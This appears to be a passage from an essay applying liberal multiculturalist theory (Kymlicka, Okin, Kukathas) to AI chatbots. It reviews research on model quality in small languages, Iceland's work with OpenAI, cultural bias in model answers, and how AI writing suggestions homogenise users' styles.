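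### Protecting a group and restricting its members

Kymlicka safeguards those members mainly by distinguishing external protections from internal restrictions. He accepts external protections, which shield a group from outsiders' decisions, if they make groups more equal and don't let one group oppress another. He rejects internal restrictions that limit members' basic civil and political liberties.

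His example of toleration without individual freedom is the Ottoman Empire, which let Greek Orthodox, Armenian and Jewish communities run their own religious affairs. In *Autonomy, Toleration, and Group Rights* (1996), Halbertal explains that each community could impose its way of life on its own members. The Muslim rulers tolerated the Jews, but this toleration did not protect a Jew who disagreed with his own community. A company that gave every community its own chatbot and let community leaders write the rules would recreate this system.

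Suppose a minority's council asks for the public library's chatbot to answer in the minority language. As long as anyone can ask the chatbot to switch languages, the request passes Kymlicka's test, just as a default language for a school's AI tutor does.

Halley objects in *Culture Constrains* that Kymlicka's test catches only the restrictions a group intends. Suppose the chatbot is much worse in the minority language, and a woman who asks about a lump in her breast gets a vague answer. The council didn't intend this, but it could have predicted it by trying the chatbot for an afternoon. According to Herr, Kymlicka sometimes excuses internal restrictions that are "unavoidable by-products" of protecting the group. This one is avoidable, because the chatbot could warn the woman and offer her a fuller answer in the majority language. Good intentions won't help her, so the council should have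 to show that it looked for such effects.

A second request is much easier to judge. The leaders of a closed religious community ask that the chatbot on members' phones refuse to tell members about leaving, including how to rent a room or open a bank account. This is an intentional internal restriction. Kukathas would leave communities much freer than Kymlicka would, but he should object as well, because a right to leave is of little use to someone who can't find out how to leave.

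The leaders might borrow Halbertal's warning that a liberalism based on autonomy may impose one idea of the good life on people who don't value autonomy. But an honest answer to a member who asks about leaving imposes nothing on a contented member, who has no need to ask. The community can still tell its members why they should stay.

Kymlicka thinks a state should negotiate with an illiberal national minority rather than force it to drop the restrictions that liberals condemn, except in extreme cases such as slavery or genocide. He argues that the minority has its own claim to self-government and that liberal institutions tend not to last when outsiders impose them. Kukathas asks what purpose Kymlicka's liberal principles then serve. Herr finds it inconsistent to leave illiberal national minorities alone while holding immigrants to liberal standards.

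Kymlicka's restraint, whatever its merits as a policy for states, does not help the leaders here, because leaving a community alone doesn't require supplying it with software to control its members. A developer that declines to build the refusal isn't forcing liberalism on anyone. The leaders can still tell members not to use the chatbot.

### Okin's objection

In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, the political theorist Susan Moller Okin argues that protecting a culture often conflicts with making its women equal, particularly when the group controls marriage and divorce. She describes an Indian Muslim woman, a mother of five, whose husband, a successful lawyer, divorced her after forty years. At 73 she was expected to live on support from her birth family or on charity. The Supreme Court ordered her husband to support her, but many Muslims objected to the court interpreting their law,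 and in 1986 the government passed a statute overturning the judgment.

Okin uses the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that how easily people can leave a situation affects how much influence they have in it. A husband who can divorce whenever he likes has more power over everyday decisions than a wife who can't. The same idea counts against Kukathas's reliance on a right to leave the community. If a woman would lose her income and her family by leaving, the community's leaders have little reason to fear that she will go.

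*Women and Moral Diversity*, in The Hedgehog Review, says Kymlicka believes that feminism and multiculturalism can be reconciled. He too rejects deliberate restrictions on women's liberties, but Halley's objection applies again, since many rules that hold women back were not written for that purpose.

Spinner-Halev (2001), in *Feminism, Multiculturalism, Oppression*, replies that feminists like Okin overlook the difference between oppressed groups and others. He thinks Israel may reasonably reduce the power of Jewish religious leaders over marriage, but that it is different for a mostly Jewish legislature to change Muslim family law. This is a serious argument about who should reform a community's laws, but it does not support keeping women ignorant of them. A chatbot that tells a Muslim woman in Haifa what she can claim in a divorce does not change her community's law.

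Okin also insists that anyone who claims rights for a group must make sure its women are consulted, not just its elders or its men. If a council wants a chatbot to give marriage advice from the group's tradition, the women who will live with that advice should help say what the tradition is. Okin has suggested including younger women whom the group's leaders have not won over in such negotiations. Bhabha, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, thinks this smacks a little of "divide and rule." A company could keep looking until it found women who agreed with it. Choosing the women by lottery would address much of this worry, because neither the company nor the elders would pick them.

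### When a majority writes the policy

A minority may get an unfair hearing even if its spokesman is excellent. Kymlicka and his colleagues asked Canadians eight questions about various groups' commitment to Canada, such as whether their members would make sacrifices for other Canadians or volunteer to fight in a war. Respondents judged indigenous peoples, French-speaking Quebeckers and immigrants less committed on all eight. These judgements reduced support for giving minorities access to general welfare programmes and for spending on their particular needs. Kymlicka calls this a membership penalty. Perceived commitment mattered more than beliefs about minorities' need or effort, and respondents generally accepted that minorities were worse off through no fault of their own.

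Kymlicka suspects that the national story causes the penalty. The majority is at the centre of that story, so its demands look like concern for the country, while a minority's look selfish. He admits that this is speculation and that one survey in one country can't show what causes the penalty or what would remove it. But Baycan-Herzog describes this research as finding similar judgements throughout Western societies, with immigrants at the bottom.

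Suppose a ministry has money for new training text and must choose between digitising the majority's old newspapers and recording the last fluent speakers of a minority language. If other majorities judge as Canadians did, many voters will see the newspapers as an investment in the nation and the recordings as a favour to a group that doesn't care about the nation. The recordings may be far more urgent, but a referendum would not reliably show whether they are.

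A similar problem could arise if the ministry recruits a panel to judge which answers suit the national culture. Kymlicka cites evidence that people, including minorities, automatically give more weight to those they regard as typical members of the nation. Adding a few minority members to the panel may therefore change its decisions less than the ministry expects.

Baycan-Herzog thinks Kymlicka's remedies don't go far enough. Kymlicka has suggested keeping nationhood in the background, as a television weather map does when it shows Denmark without comment, because drawing attention to it seems to make people harsher towards minorities. She replies that nationhood can exclude people precisely when nobody thinks about it. She seems right at least about chatbots, because a chatbot may write "our ancestors" to a user who has just said she grew up in Eritrea, whereas a weather map shows every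 viewer the same country.

She also asks why the researchers didn't ask immigrants how they see the majority's relationship to the nation. A ministry could easily make the same mistake by surveying citizens about what newcomers need from AI without asking the newcomers. She also points to research that attributes hostility toward immigrants to the success of right-wing populist parties. If that is correct, the penalty may grow or shrink from one election to the next, and minorities need policy protections that a new minister can't quietly remove.

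Minorities can win some of these protections by campaigning, but Kymlicka warns that this works badly for groups that are small, poor and scattered. A people that makes up one or two per cent of the population, as the Roma do in some countries, is unlikely to win a part in drafting an AI policy by campaigning, so the majority will have to invite it.

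## Testing the effect on language

Suppose a ministry invites a small minority to help draft its AI policy, and the minority's delegates say that AI is pushing their language out. They could mean that chatbots write the language badly, that old people can no longer deal with the tax office, or that teenagers have started texting each other in the majority language. The argument that freedom depends on a secure culture gives these complaints very different weight.

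### What would count as evidence

The freedom argument is about what people are able to do. To establish that AI has narrowed a community's options, the delegates need to show that a service people rely on now runs through an AI system, that the system works badly in their language, that some members can't manage in the larger language, and that those members have no other way to get the service. If the tax office still has a telephone line with a clerk who speaks the language, older members may be annoyed, but they haven't lost an option.

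They also need to show that AI is the cause. The best time to test this is when a government introduces a system one region at a time. A researcher can then compare regions that have closed their counters with regions that haven't yet, and count how many people who speak only the minority language manage to claim a benefit. If claims fall among them but not among their bilingual neighbours, the new system is probably responsible. Comparing one region before and after the change gives weaker evidence, because the benefit rules may have changed at the same time.

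It is harder to test whether AI makes people switch languages, because people switch slowly and for many reasons. A researcher would need to know which language teenagers used before they had chatbots, and to compare them with similar teenagers who got chatbots later. A census that counts speakers every ten years doesn't provide the data for that comparison.

### How well models handle small languages

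Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is about how well the models work. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) tested 53 models in 30 languages. The three researchers work for RWS, a language-services company that may have a commercial interest in showing where models fall short. In their main test, a model translates English sentences into another language and then back into English. Three models from different companies compare the two English versions to produce a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the meaning survived. Three professional linguists scored 300 of the same pairs, and their average scores correlated fairly well with the models' (0.78).

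On the harder sentences, models averaged 0.88 in German and 0.29 in Fijian. The number of speakers explains little of this gap. Icelandic and Fijian each have roughly 350,000 speakers, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.90 in Icelandic and 0.49 in Fijian. It scored 0.50 in Kinyarwanda, which has about 13 million speakers.

A language's share of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, predicts its average score much better. The correlation between the score and the logarithm of that share is 0.86, so each tenfold increase in share goes with roughly the same gain in score. Icelandic's share is only 0.038 per cent, but that is 380 times Fijian's. Maltese is an exception, averaging about 0.74 despite a very small share. Burkert and colleagues attribute this to carefully prepared translations and steady investment in an official language of the European Union.

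The gap is also narrowing. Across successive releases, the average for the ten languages with the least text rose from 0.33 to 0.51, and the best recent models reach about 0.74. But a public office may not buy the best version. GPT-5.4 scored 0.68 in Fijian when it reasoned at length before answering, which costs more, and 0.42 when it didn't reason.

Burkert and colleagues also tested grammar, with sentences that linguists had written to fool models. The best model scored only 0.36, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Models scored between 0.68 and 0.94 on more ordinary mistakes, so they could still be useful for checking a pupil's essay, even though they miss subtle errors. *Irish-BLiMP* (2025) uses a simpler format for Irish, in which the model picks the grammatical sentence from a pair.

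Tests in small languages can be poor. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) checked samples from twelve Icelandic tests. They found no valid question among 250 in a machine-translated test of common sense. In another test, the answer "Turkey" had been translated as the Icelandic word for the bird. We can learn little about a model's Icelandic from its score on such questions. M-GATE avoids this problem by employing linguists, but it leaves out languages without a settled written standard, such as Kurdish. Its results may therefore make the situation look better than it is for peoples with weak institutions.

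### Language modeling bias

Some researchers argue that a shortage of text is only part of the problem. They say developers also build language technology in ways that favour the structure of certain languages, which they call "language modeling bias". If they are right, models would do worse in some languages even if developers had the same amount of text in every language.

One example is how a model takes in text. Software first cuts the text into pieces from a fixed list, typically of 50,000 to 100,000. *The Icelandic Approach* (Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs, 2024) explains that these lists have been weighted heavily towards English. A common English word often has its own entry, while a common word in a smaller language is split into several pieces. The amount of calculation typically grows with the square of the number of pieces. If the same text needs twice as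 many pieces in one language as in another, the model does about four times as much calculation to read it.

Test designers can also build in assumptions about grammar. Ingimundarson and colleagues describe a test of gender bias in translation that requires a masculine and a feminine version of each job title. The requirement works in Italian, where a professor is a *professore* or a *professoressa*. Icelandic rarely has such pairs, and in an earlier study 381 of 394 job titles were masculine. The model that prepared the Icelandic sentences therefore made up feminine words that Icelanders don't use.

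M-GATE's translation test has a similar weakness because it begins and ends in English. Fijian has several words for "we", depending on how many people are meant and whether they include the listener. A model could choose the wrong one and still get full marks, since they all translate back into English as "we".

These examples show that the bias exists, but not that it is the main reason for Fijian's low score. The link between the amount of web text and quality is almost as strong when Burkert and colleagues leave out the whole Indo-European family, to which English belongs. More text seems to help regardless of a language's structure, at least with the kinds of meaning that English can express.

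### Mor on digitally marginalised languages

The legal scholar Mor (2025), in *It's a Global Village (If You Speak the Right Language)*, objects to the usual term "low-resource languages" because it makes the gap between languages sound natural. Colonial powers and nation-states pushed many of these languages aside long before computers existed. She calls them "digitally marginalised languages", partly to stress that people can do something about the gap. Ten of the world's roughly seven thousand languages account for around 85 per cent of web content. She blames the gap on both the shortage of training text and developers' choices about design and testing.

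Mor judges the result by the philosopher Nancy Fraser's standard of "parity of participation", which requires social arrangements that let everyone take part in social life as peers. Speakers of marginalised languages lack this parity in three ways. They benefit less from language models, institutions treat their languages as worth less, and they often have no say when others make the rules. These complaints roughly match the arguments from freedom, self-respect and self-determination.

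But parity is a more demanding standard than freedom. A bilingual Fijian who has to use a chatbot in English may have all the options he needs, but he is not on equal terms with an Australian. His complaint is closer to the complaint about fairness that Patten developed after criticising the freedom argument.

Birnie (2025), in *No language left behind?*, divides the life of a digital system into input, process and output, which helps locate the barriers. For a Sorbian patient, the barrier might be too little Sorbian text, a fragment list that suits German better, or a hospital that never offers Sorbian on its menu. More text won't help her if the hospital hasn't enabled the language.

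The evidence that people now depend on AI for services is much weaker. Mor notes that companies are building language models into applications for health, education, law, finance and disaster response. People could come to depend on AI in these areas, but this doesn't show that providers have withdrawn the alternatives, such as a clinic's telephone line. Her clearest figures are about older technology. Researchers found that Google Maps showed people searching in Bengali less than one per cent of the global map, and that it covered even Kolkata better in English than in Bengali. A resident who can't find a pharmacy on the map can still ask a neighbour, so testing for dependence would require checking, service by service, whether people have another way to get what they need.

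### Iceland and OpenAI

Iceland has done more than most small countries to improve the models themselves. Between 2019 and 2023 it funded a large language technology programme that produced text collections, voice recordings and tools such as spelling checkers. It published these under licences that let anyone use them. In May 2022 its president and culture minister led a delegation to American technology companies. The most successful meeting led to a collaboration between OpenAI and Miðeind, an Icelandic software company. The Government of Iceland's *Head start for Icelandic* (2023) announced the collaboration in March 2023.

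*Government of Iceland*, a case study on OpenAI's website, describes how Miðeind's founder, Vilhjálmur Þorsteinsson, recruited 40 volunteers to train GPT-4 by reinforcement learning from human feedback. GPT-4 produced four answers to each prompt, and a volunteer chose the best and edited it into an ideal answer. Þorsteinsson's team had earlier trained GPT-3 on 300,000 Icelandic examples, with disappointing results. According to OpenAI, the new method produced results with just 100 examples.

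The case study gives examples of success and failure but no scores from before and after the volunteers' work. GPT-4 correctly gave Donald Duck's Icelandic name, Andrés Önd, which GPT-3 and ChatGPT had got wrong. But GPT-4 was a more capable model overall, so this example can't show that the volunteers' work caused the improvement. After one round of training, GPT-4's answer about whether Icelandic babies nap outdoors in their prams still had grammar and spelling mistakes.

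Besides correcting answers, Iceland had made more than four billion words of Icelandic text available to OpenAI by September 2024. The ministry says OpenAI used Icelandic text to improve GPT-4 Turbo and all later models. Miðeind also supplied tests of Icelandic, and its complaints about the fragment list contributed to a larger and more multilingual list in GPT-4o. Authors worried that models would copy their books or their style, so the language programme compromised with the Writers' Union by agreeing to break manuscripts into pieces of about 500 words, shuffle them, and leave out the authors' names by default.

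Icelandic now works fairly well in several companies' models. Ingimundarson and colleagues report that in 2024 human evaluators scored translations from English into Icelandic at 93.1 out of 100 for professional translators, 84.9 for the best machine system, and 81.9 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which relied on automatic scoring, put a fairly small specialised system first, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to Iceland's efforts, because models were improving in nearly every language. But Google's high score suggests that the open collections may have mattered more than the special relationship with OpenAI.

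Iceland has since begun another public programme, set out in the ministry's *Language Technology Programme for Icelandic 2024-2026* (2024). The University of Iceland also leads a project that won a Microsoft grant of about six million krónur (tens of thousands of dollars). According to the ministry, Iceland influences the companies by giving them data, tests and advice, but it cannot order them to change anything.

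The freedom argument supports only part of what Iceland wants. OpenAI says most Icelanders speak English or another second language, so many of them could have used a chatbot in English if its Icelandic had stayed poor. Those who couldn't, including young children, had a claim based on freedom. But Icelanders also fear that Icelandic will stop being the country's default language, and bilingual adults can cause that by switching to English, without losing any options themselves.

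For the same reason, test scores alone can't show who has lost freedom. Gemini 2.5 Pro does about equally badly in Fijian and Kinyarwanda. English is an official language of Fiji, so many Fijian speakers can switch to it, while many people in Rwanda speak only Kinyarwanda. If both governments moved their services to that model, the Rwandans would probably lose more freedom.

### An invented example

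Imagine a language with 100,000 speakers, 4,000 of whom can't use the country's larger language. The government closes its service counters and moves benefits, taxes and clinic appointments to an AI system that works only in the larger language.

The 4,000 lose options on the day the counters close. Suppose 2,500 of them have a relative who will use the system for them, and the remaining 1,500 have no access. The 2,500 still lose some control over their own affairs. For example, a woman might have to tell her son about her bladder trouble before she can see a doctor. The other 96,000 can still use every service, though some may resent having to use the larger language.

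Suppose that over the next thirty years 30,000 of the speakers die, including 3,000 of the 4,000, and that parents in the community have 30,000 children, who all learn the larger language. If the counters had stayed open, 90 per cent of the children would also have learned the small language. Because official life has moved to the larger language, fewer parents pass the small one on, and only 60 per cent of the children learn it.

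| | Today | In 30 years, if the counters had stayed open | In 30 years, with the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers of the small language | 100,000 | 97,000 | 88,000 |
| Those who can't use the larger language | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

So the system leaves the small language with 9,000 fewer speakers after a generation. That is more than twice the number of people who lost access to services, and it is the loss that would show up in a census. But these 9,000 people grow up with schools, jobs and friends in the larger language, and they can talk to their parents, who speak both. They have a full context of choice, which De Schutter thinks people can have after a slow language shift like the one in Brussels.

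Some adults, like De Schutter's songwriter or Patten's Welsh speaker, may lose freedom as the language declines. But we can't tell from the figure of 9,000 how many adults are in that position. The figure of 4,000 should also be read with care, because someone who can buy bread in the larger language may be unable to appeal against a decision about her pension. A survey should ask what people can do in a language, not just whether they speak it.

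The two losses also need different remedies. If each of the 4,000 needed an interpreter for three hours a year, the total would be 12,000 hours, or the work of seven or eight full-time interpreters. Providing these interpreters would restore their access but probably do little to make parents pass the language on. A council that wants to prevent the decline as well will have to argue from something other than freedom, such as fairness or the members' shared interest in keeping the language.

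### Could translation save small languages?

Better technology might make the interpreters unnecessary. The Icelandic ministry argues that translation and multilingual chatbots let people use services in Icelandic that would otherwise be available only in English. Automatic subtitles, and eventually dubbing, could help children learn Icelandic from videos and games that now teach them English.

The ministry adds that a company shouldn't suffer for working in Icelandic while its competitors "cop out" by using only English. It compares the English-only company to someone who defects in a prisoner's dilemma, where each person gains by not cooperating but everyone would be better off if all cooperated. This is close to Miller's argument about a shared good. Translation could make it cheaper for companies to use Icelandic, so that fewer would need a rule to keep them using it.

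Thorbecke (2025), in *Dying Languages Won't Be Saved by AI*, doubts that AI can rescue endangered languages, because models handle languages with little digital text poorly. That objection will weaken if models keep improving. A more lasting worry is that good translation might give people less reason to use a small language. About 18 per cent of Iceland's population speak Icelandic as a second language, but a Polish nurse who moves to Akureyri may never learn it if she has a reliable AI translator. An Icelandic novelist might write in English and have a machine produce the Icelandic edition.

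But translation also reduces people's reasons to leave a small language. An Icelandic electrician who can read any manual in Icelandic has less need of English. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to track what newcomers and parents do, for example whether fewer immigrants sign up for Icelandic classes once good translation is available. They would also have to monitor the quality of the language. Ingimundarson and colleagues warn that when a language has little human writing, developers rely more on machine-generated text, whose errors can build up as later models train on it.

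Even if translation did reduce the use of Icelandic, the nurse and the electrician would both have more options. The freedom argument therefore favours good translation, as long as the translation stays available. People who stop learning the larger language because a company's product translates everything for them will lose access to that language if the company drops theirs or charges more than they can pay. In the invented example, this could affect many more than 4,000 people, so a government that relies on such a product should keep another way for them to reach its services.

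## Testing the effect on public culture

An Icelander whose chatbot writes flawless Icelandic could still find his emails to his boss starting to sound Californian. People who worry about this often conflate three claims: that models' answers resemble one culture more than others, that using a model changes what people write or think, and that these changes weaken a people's shared public culture.

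None of these claims implies the next. A model might answer survey questions as an American would, but its users might only ask it to fix spreadsheets. An Indian woman who lets a model write her request for leave may still talk, vote and celebrate as she did before.

The claims also need different evidence. To show resemblance, researchers only have to compare a model's answers with people's. To show influence, they have to compare people who write with a model to similar people who write without one. To show that a public culture has weakened, they would have to follow what a people shares, such as its newspapers, schoolbooks and ceremonies, over many years, and separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes in that time.

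### Giving a model a survey

Many comparisons use the World Values Survey, which asks people in about 120 countries about matters such as religion, family and authority. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel reduced ten of its questions to two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. Each country's average answers determine its position on a map of the two scales. A researcher can put the same ten questions to a model and see which countries it is closest to on the map.

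In *Fluent but Foreign* (2025), Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues used this map to test twelve models, six of them built for India. They also gave the models 94 international poll questions on which Indians and Americans disagree, and questions about customs, such as whether a dinner guest may eat with her left hand. The Indian models were no closer to Indian norms than the global ones. Rewording the prompts to draw out Indian answers hardly helped, and training a global model further on Indian text sometimes made it worse.

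Their most striking result is that an average American is a better guide to Indian values than any of the Indian models. They take this as a sign that the models reflect American culture. But if Americans are closer to Indians than the models are, the models can't simply be repeating American opinion. The models might, for example, be more secular than either country. Most of them were also small, and the strongest, OpenAI's GPT-4o, is now old.

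A model's answers to a questionnaire can also mean something different from a person's. Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked Gemini, ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek how well 40 short descriptions of people, such as a man who likes to be in charge, fitted them. All three gave high ratings to descriptions of kind and fair-minded people. DeepSeek gave unusually low ratings to descriptions of people who want power or success, and one of its explanations was "As an AI, I don't have personal goals". Gemini gave a similar explanation, but its rating was "a little like me". The gap may therefore come from how each company trained its model to talk about being a machine, rather than from Chinese modesty. The size of the gap is also very uncertain, and the true difference could be enormous or almost nothing.

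A model's answers can also depend on how a question is worded. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, found this when she asked PaLM, a Google model from 2022, how important religion was in its life and then how unimportant it was. She therefore words each question in several ways and compares the whole spread of a model's answers with the spread in each country. On whether people would object to homosexual neighbours, the model she tested came closest to Russia and Vietnam and was furthest from the Netherlands. This result doesn't fit a simple account of Western bias, though newer models might answer differently.

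Johnson looks at the whole spread of answers because an average can describe nobody. If half a country thinks divorce is always wrong and the other half sees nothing wrong with it, the average answer is "sometimes wrong", which hardly anyone believes. National averages are particularly unhelpful to minorities without a state, since a model could match Spain's average perfectly and still be wrong about what Basques believe.

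Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, object both to the averaging and to using nationality as a stand-in for culture. They think this stand-in reduces culture to a list of facts and attitudes, when people live it in particular situations. They borrow the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's example of a wink and a twitch, which are the same movement of the eyelid but mean different things. Similarly, a model could score 90 per cent in a quiz about Singapore and still treat an aunt's reproach as only a polite question. They conclude that only a particular answer to a particular person can fit a culture, so researchers should use fieldwork and listen to users. *TALES* (2025), for example, used focus groups, a survey and expert annotators to study how model-written stories represent India.

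This is a good account of what surveys miss. But a people that complains about a foreign model needs evidence that outsiders can check, and fieldwork alone may not persuade a company that the problem is widespread. A people can at least use a survey to find which subjects to look into more closely.

### Writing with suggestions

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, directly tested how AI suggestions influence writing. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had each lived in one country all their lives. Each participant wrote four short pieces in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks off. They randomly assigned 36 Indians and 29 Americans to see suggestions from GPT-4o of up to ten words, which appeared in grey as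 the participants typed and which they could accept by pressing a key. The other 24 Indians and 29 Americans wrote without suggestions.

The researchers didn't tell GPT-4o to favour America, but the first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Indians still used it more than Americans did. It supplied 53 per cent of the text in the Indians' essays and 42 per cent in the Americans'. Both groups finished about a third faster, but Indians gained less speed from each suggestion they accepted, and they edited suggestions in slightly more of their essays.

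To test whether the essays had become more alike, the researchers converted each essay into a long list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how close the lists were for Indian and American essays on the same topic. They also trained a simple program to predict the writer's country.

| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of Indian and American essays (1 = identical) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
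| Correct guesses of the writer's country, all essays | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Correct guesses of the writer's country, emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |
| Indians who chose an Indian public figure | 13 of 24 | 16 of 36 |
| Indians who chose Christmas | 3 of 24 | 5 of 36 |

The rise in similarity is modest, at a little under half a standard deviation (Cohen's *d* = 0.44). Essays also became more alike within each country (0.26 for Indians and 0.33 for Americans), so part of the convergence comes from suggestions making everyone's writing more alike. To see who was moving towards whom, the researchers compared Indians who had suggestions with Americans who didn't, and Americans who had them with Indians who didn't. Indians moved towards Americans' natural style (0.22) more than Americans moved towards Indians' (0.12), but both effects are small. The statistical tests also make the findings look firmer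 than they are, because they treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent evidence when only 118 people wrote them.

The result for the emails is more impressive. The program was right 60 per cent of the time, hardly better than the 55 per cent or so it would have scored by guessing "Indian" every time. A request for leave contains little about food or festivals that would reveal the writer's nationality, which suggests that the style had changed. The researchers also checked whether the suggestions had simply corrected Indians' grammar, but this didn't explain the convergence.

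There is much less evidence that the suggestions changed what people cared about. Fewer Indians chose an Indian celebrity and slightly more chose Christmas, but the groups were so small that these differences could easily be due to chance.

### Later experiments

*Fluent but Foreign* also includes an experiment in which 115 Indians wrote with suggestions from one Indian and one global model. Both models made the writing more Western or more exotic. If that holds more widely, a people can't solve the problem just by getting its model from a domestic company.

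Users can resist, however. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) had 149 Indians and Americans write with AI, and again found that Indians relied on it more. But people who first saw a chart of "the AI's values" relied on it about 20 per cent less on average. Most of the AI's suggestions were neutral on the values in the chart, so a reminder that a model can have a slant may be enough to make people write more for themselves.

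Developers can probably reduce the sameness as well. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports that giving the AI varied personas can lessen the effect. In the study, 100 people wrote very short stories, and some could ask the AI for plot ideas.

Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, found that AI drafts can make Japanese writers less apologetic and American writers more so. They had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write three emails to a supervisor in their own languages. Participants wrote the first email alone and could start the other two from AI drafts, one direct and one full of apologies and polite hedges. The researchers counted apologies and hedges per 100 words. Compared with their first email, Japanese participants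 used 3.70 fewer with the direct draft, and Americans used 4.90 more with the apologetic one. Drafts that suited the writer's own culture changed the count by only 0.23 for Japanese participants and 0.53 for Americans.

Sakai and colleagues conclude that AI influences writers most when its style clashes with theirs. But on average, more than 85 per cent of the words in the final emails came from the AI's draft. If people keep nearly all of a draft, the one least like their own writing will necessarily take their emails furthest from their usual style. The researchers also chose the most contrasting drafts they could get, to make any effect easier to detect. The clash may be milder in ordinary use, because the models wrote noticeably more apologetic and indirect drafts when prompted in Japanese than in English.

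The analysis also leaves out people who didn't ask for both drafts. This excluded 3 of 89 Japanese participants and 50 of 139 Americans. One American who never asked for a draft said that writing from their own feelings "feels more genuine." The effect on a whole workforce would therefore be smaller than the effect on those who use the tool.

None of this shows a lasting change, because nobody checked how the participants wrote a month later without AI. The evidence about thinking is also limited. Sakai and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who used a biased writing assistant expressed opinions closer to the ones it was biased towards. This shows that such influence is possible, but not how often an assistant that nobody has deliberately biased changes anyone's mind.

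### From emails to a shared culture

Ethan Zuckerman, an American media scholar, set out the larger worry in a lecture in Copenhagen in late 2025. Gramsci wanted to know why Italy's labour protests led to Mussolini when Russia's had led to a revolution. Part of his answer was that schools, newspapers and the church had made the existing order look like common sense. But this kind of dominance is fragile, so institutions have to keep renewing it. Zuckerman fears that language models will now renew it automatically. They learn mostly from text by Western, educated and fairly rich people, and they produce more text with the same assumptions. Some of that text ends up online, where developers collect it to train the next models, and each round makes those assumptions harder to dislodge.

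The claim about whose text the models learn from is well supported, but there is weaker support for the claim that their values are hard to change. Zuckerman gives the example of Elon Musk, whose company seems unable to make its model Grok reflect his politics without crude instructions that users notice. Zuckerman also cites a study in which Grok and four other models agreed with each other on nearly every pair of contradictory statements. But one of those pairs was about whether the earth is 6,000 or billions of years old, and agreement on that isn't evidence of cultural domination. Sakai and colleagues' drafts show that a model's manners, at least, can vary a good deal with the language of the prompt.

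The claim that there is a feedback loop rests mostly on inference. Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, cites research showing that models trained repeatedly on other models' output lose the variety of the original text. She compares this to the German foresters who replaced mixed woodland with rows of timber trees. Yields rose at first, but generations later the soil was poor and the trees were dying. The comparison is imperfect because developers can choose what to train on, and people also learn their culture from parents and neighbours.

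Sakai and colleagues suggest that AI-drafted emails may change what recipients expect, and so in time how everyone writes, but they say they didn't measure people's underlying norms. Their experiment also gives some reason to worry less, because Japanese employees writing without AI were still clearly more apologetic and polite than Americans after decades of international business and shared software.

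News writing would be a better place to look for a change in public culture than emails from an experiment. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) studies the spread of words associated with AI in news writing. But a newspaper can pick up some of the words that chatbots use often and still report on what its readers have in common. A researcher could compare regional papers that began drafting with AI in different years, and ask local readers which articles could have come from anywhere.

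Even if Zuckerman is right about all this, his argument doesn't clearly favour nations. The schools and newspapers that worried Gramsci were Italy's own, and liberal nationalists want a people to have institutions like these. Gramsci grew up speaking Sardinian as well as Italian. A Sardinian who accepts the argument has reason to fear a model shaped by the government in Rome as well as one from California.

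### Stereotypes and generic descriptions

Most of the evidence of demeaning portrayals comes from older systems. Schmer-Galunder reports that image generators tend to show Middle Eastern men as bearded and brown-skinned and Middle Eastern women in traditional dress, while treating white people as the default. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha cite a 2021 study in which language models depicted Muslims as terrorists.

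Zuckerman describes a test in which researchers asked models questions such as which of two women, one Arab and one Jewish, was a bad driver. A model trained on a large collection of web pages favoured Jewish characters over Muslim ones. The gap was smaller in a model trained on the *New York Times*, and it disappeared in one trained on text from Al Jazeera, the Qatar-based news network. So the choice of training text matters, but a question that forces a model to pick one of two women may bring out an association that rarely appears in ordinary answers, especially after post-training.

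All these examples concern religious or ethnic groups or a whole region, so they give a Jordanian and an Iraqi the same grounds for complaint. They don't show how current chatbots portray any particular nation. A researcher could find out without much expense by asking a chatbot for thousands of crime stories set in Vienna, varying the characters' nationalities, and counting how often the Romanian is the thief and how often he is the detective.

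Blandness may be a more common problem. Indians who wrote about Diwali without suggestions mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while those who wrote with suggestions tended to mention sweets, presents and family gatherings, which are part of almost any festival. On biryani, writers without suggestions gave regional recipes and side dishes, while writers with suggestions praised its "rich" and "aromatic" flavours. Zuckerman has a Kashmiri colleague who asks ChatGPT for story ideas. It describes London and Paris well, but it gives Srinagar only the generic details of a poor country, which might convince an American but not someone from the city.

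The dignity argument counts strongly against associating Muslims with terrorism. It is weaker against a dull paragraph about Diwali that leaves out a goddess, since the omission doesn't treat Hindus as inferior. On Taylor's account, harm would begin if Indians came to see their own customs as a tourist sees them. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha fear that this could happen, and that people might even come to feel their culture is inferior, but their experiment didn't measure how participants felt about being Indian.

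### When a change becomes a loss

The Indian participants were as able to write about Laxmi with suggestions as without them, but some pressed a key to accept a suggestion instead. Patten would call this a change in what people do, which is not a problem under the freedom argument. It would be a problem if people couldn't refuse the suggestions. Suppose a Japanese company made its staff send whatever an email tool drafted, and the tool left out the apologies that their clients expect. An employee who lost clients because she seemed rude would have fewer options than before, even though she knew how to apologise.

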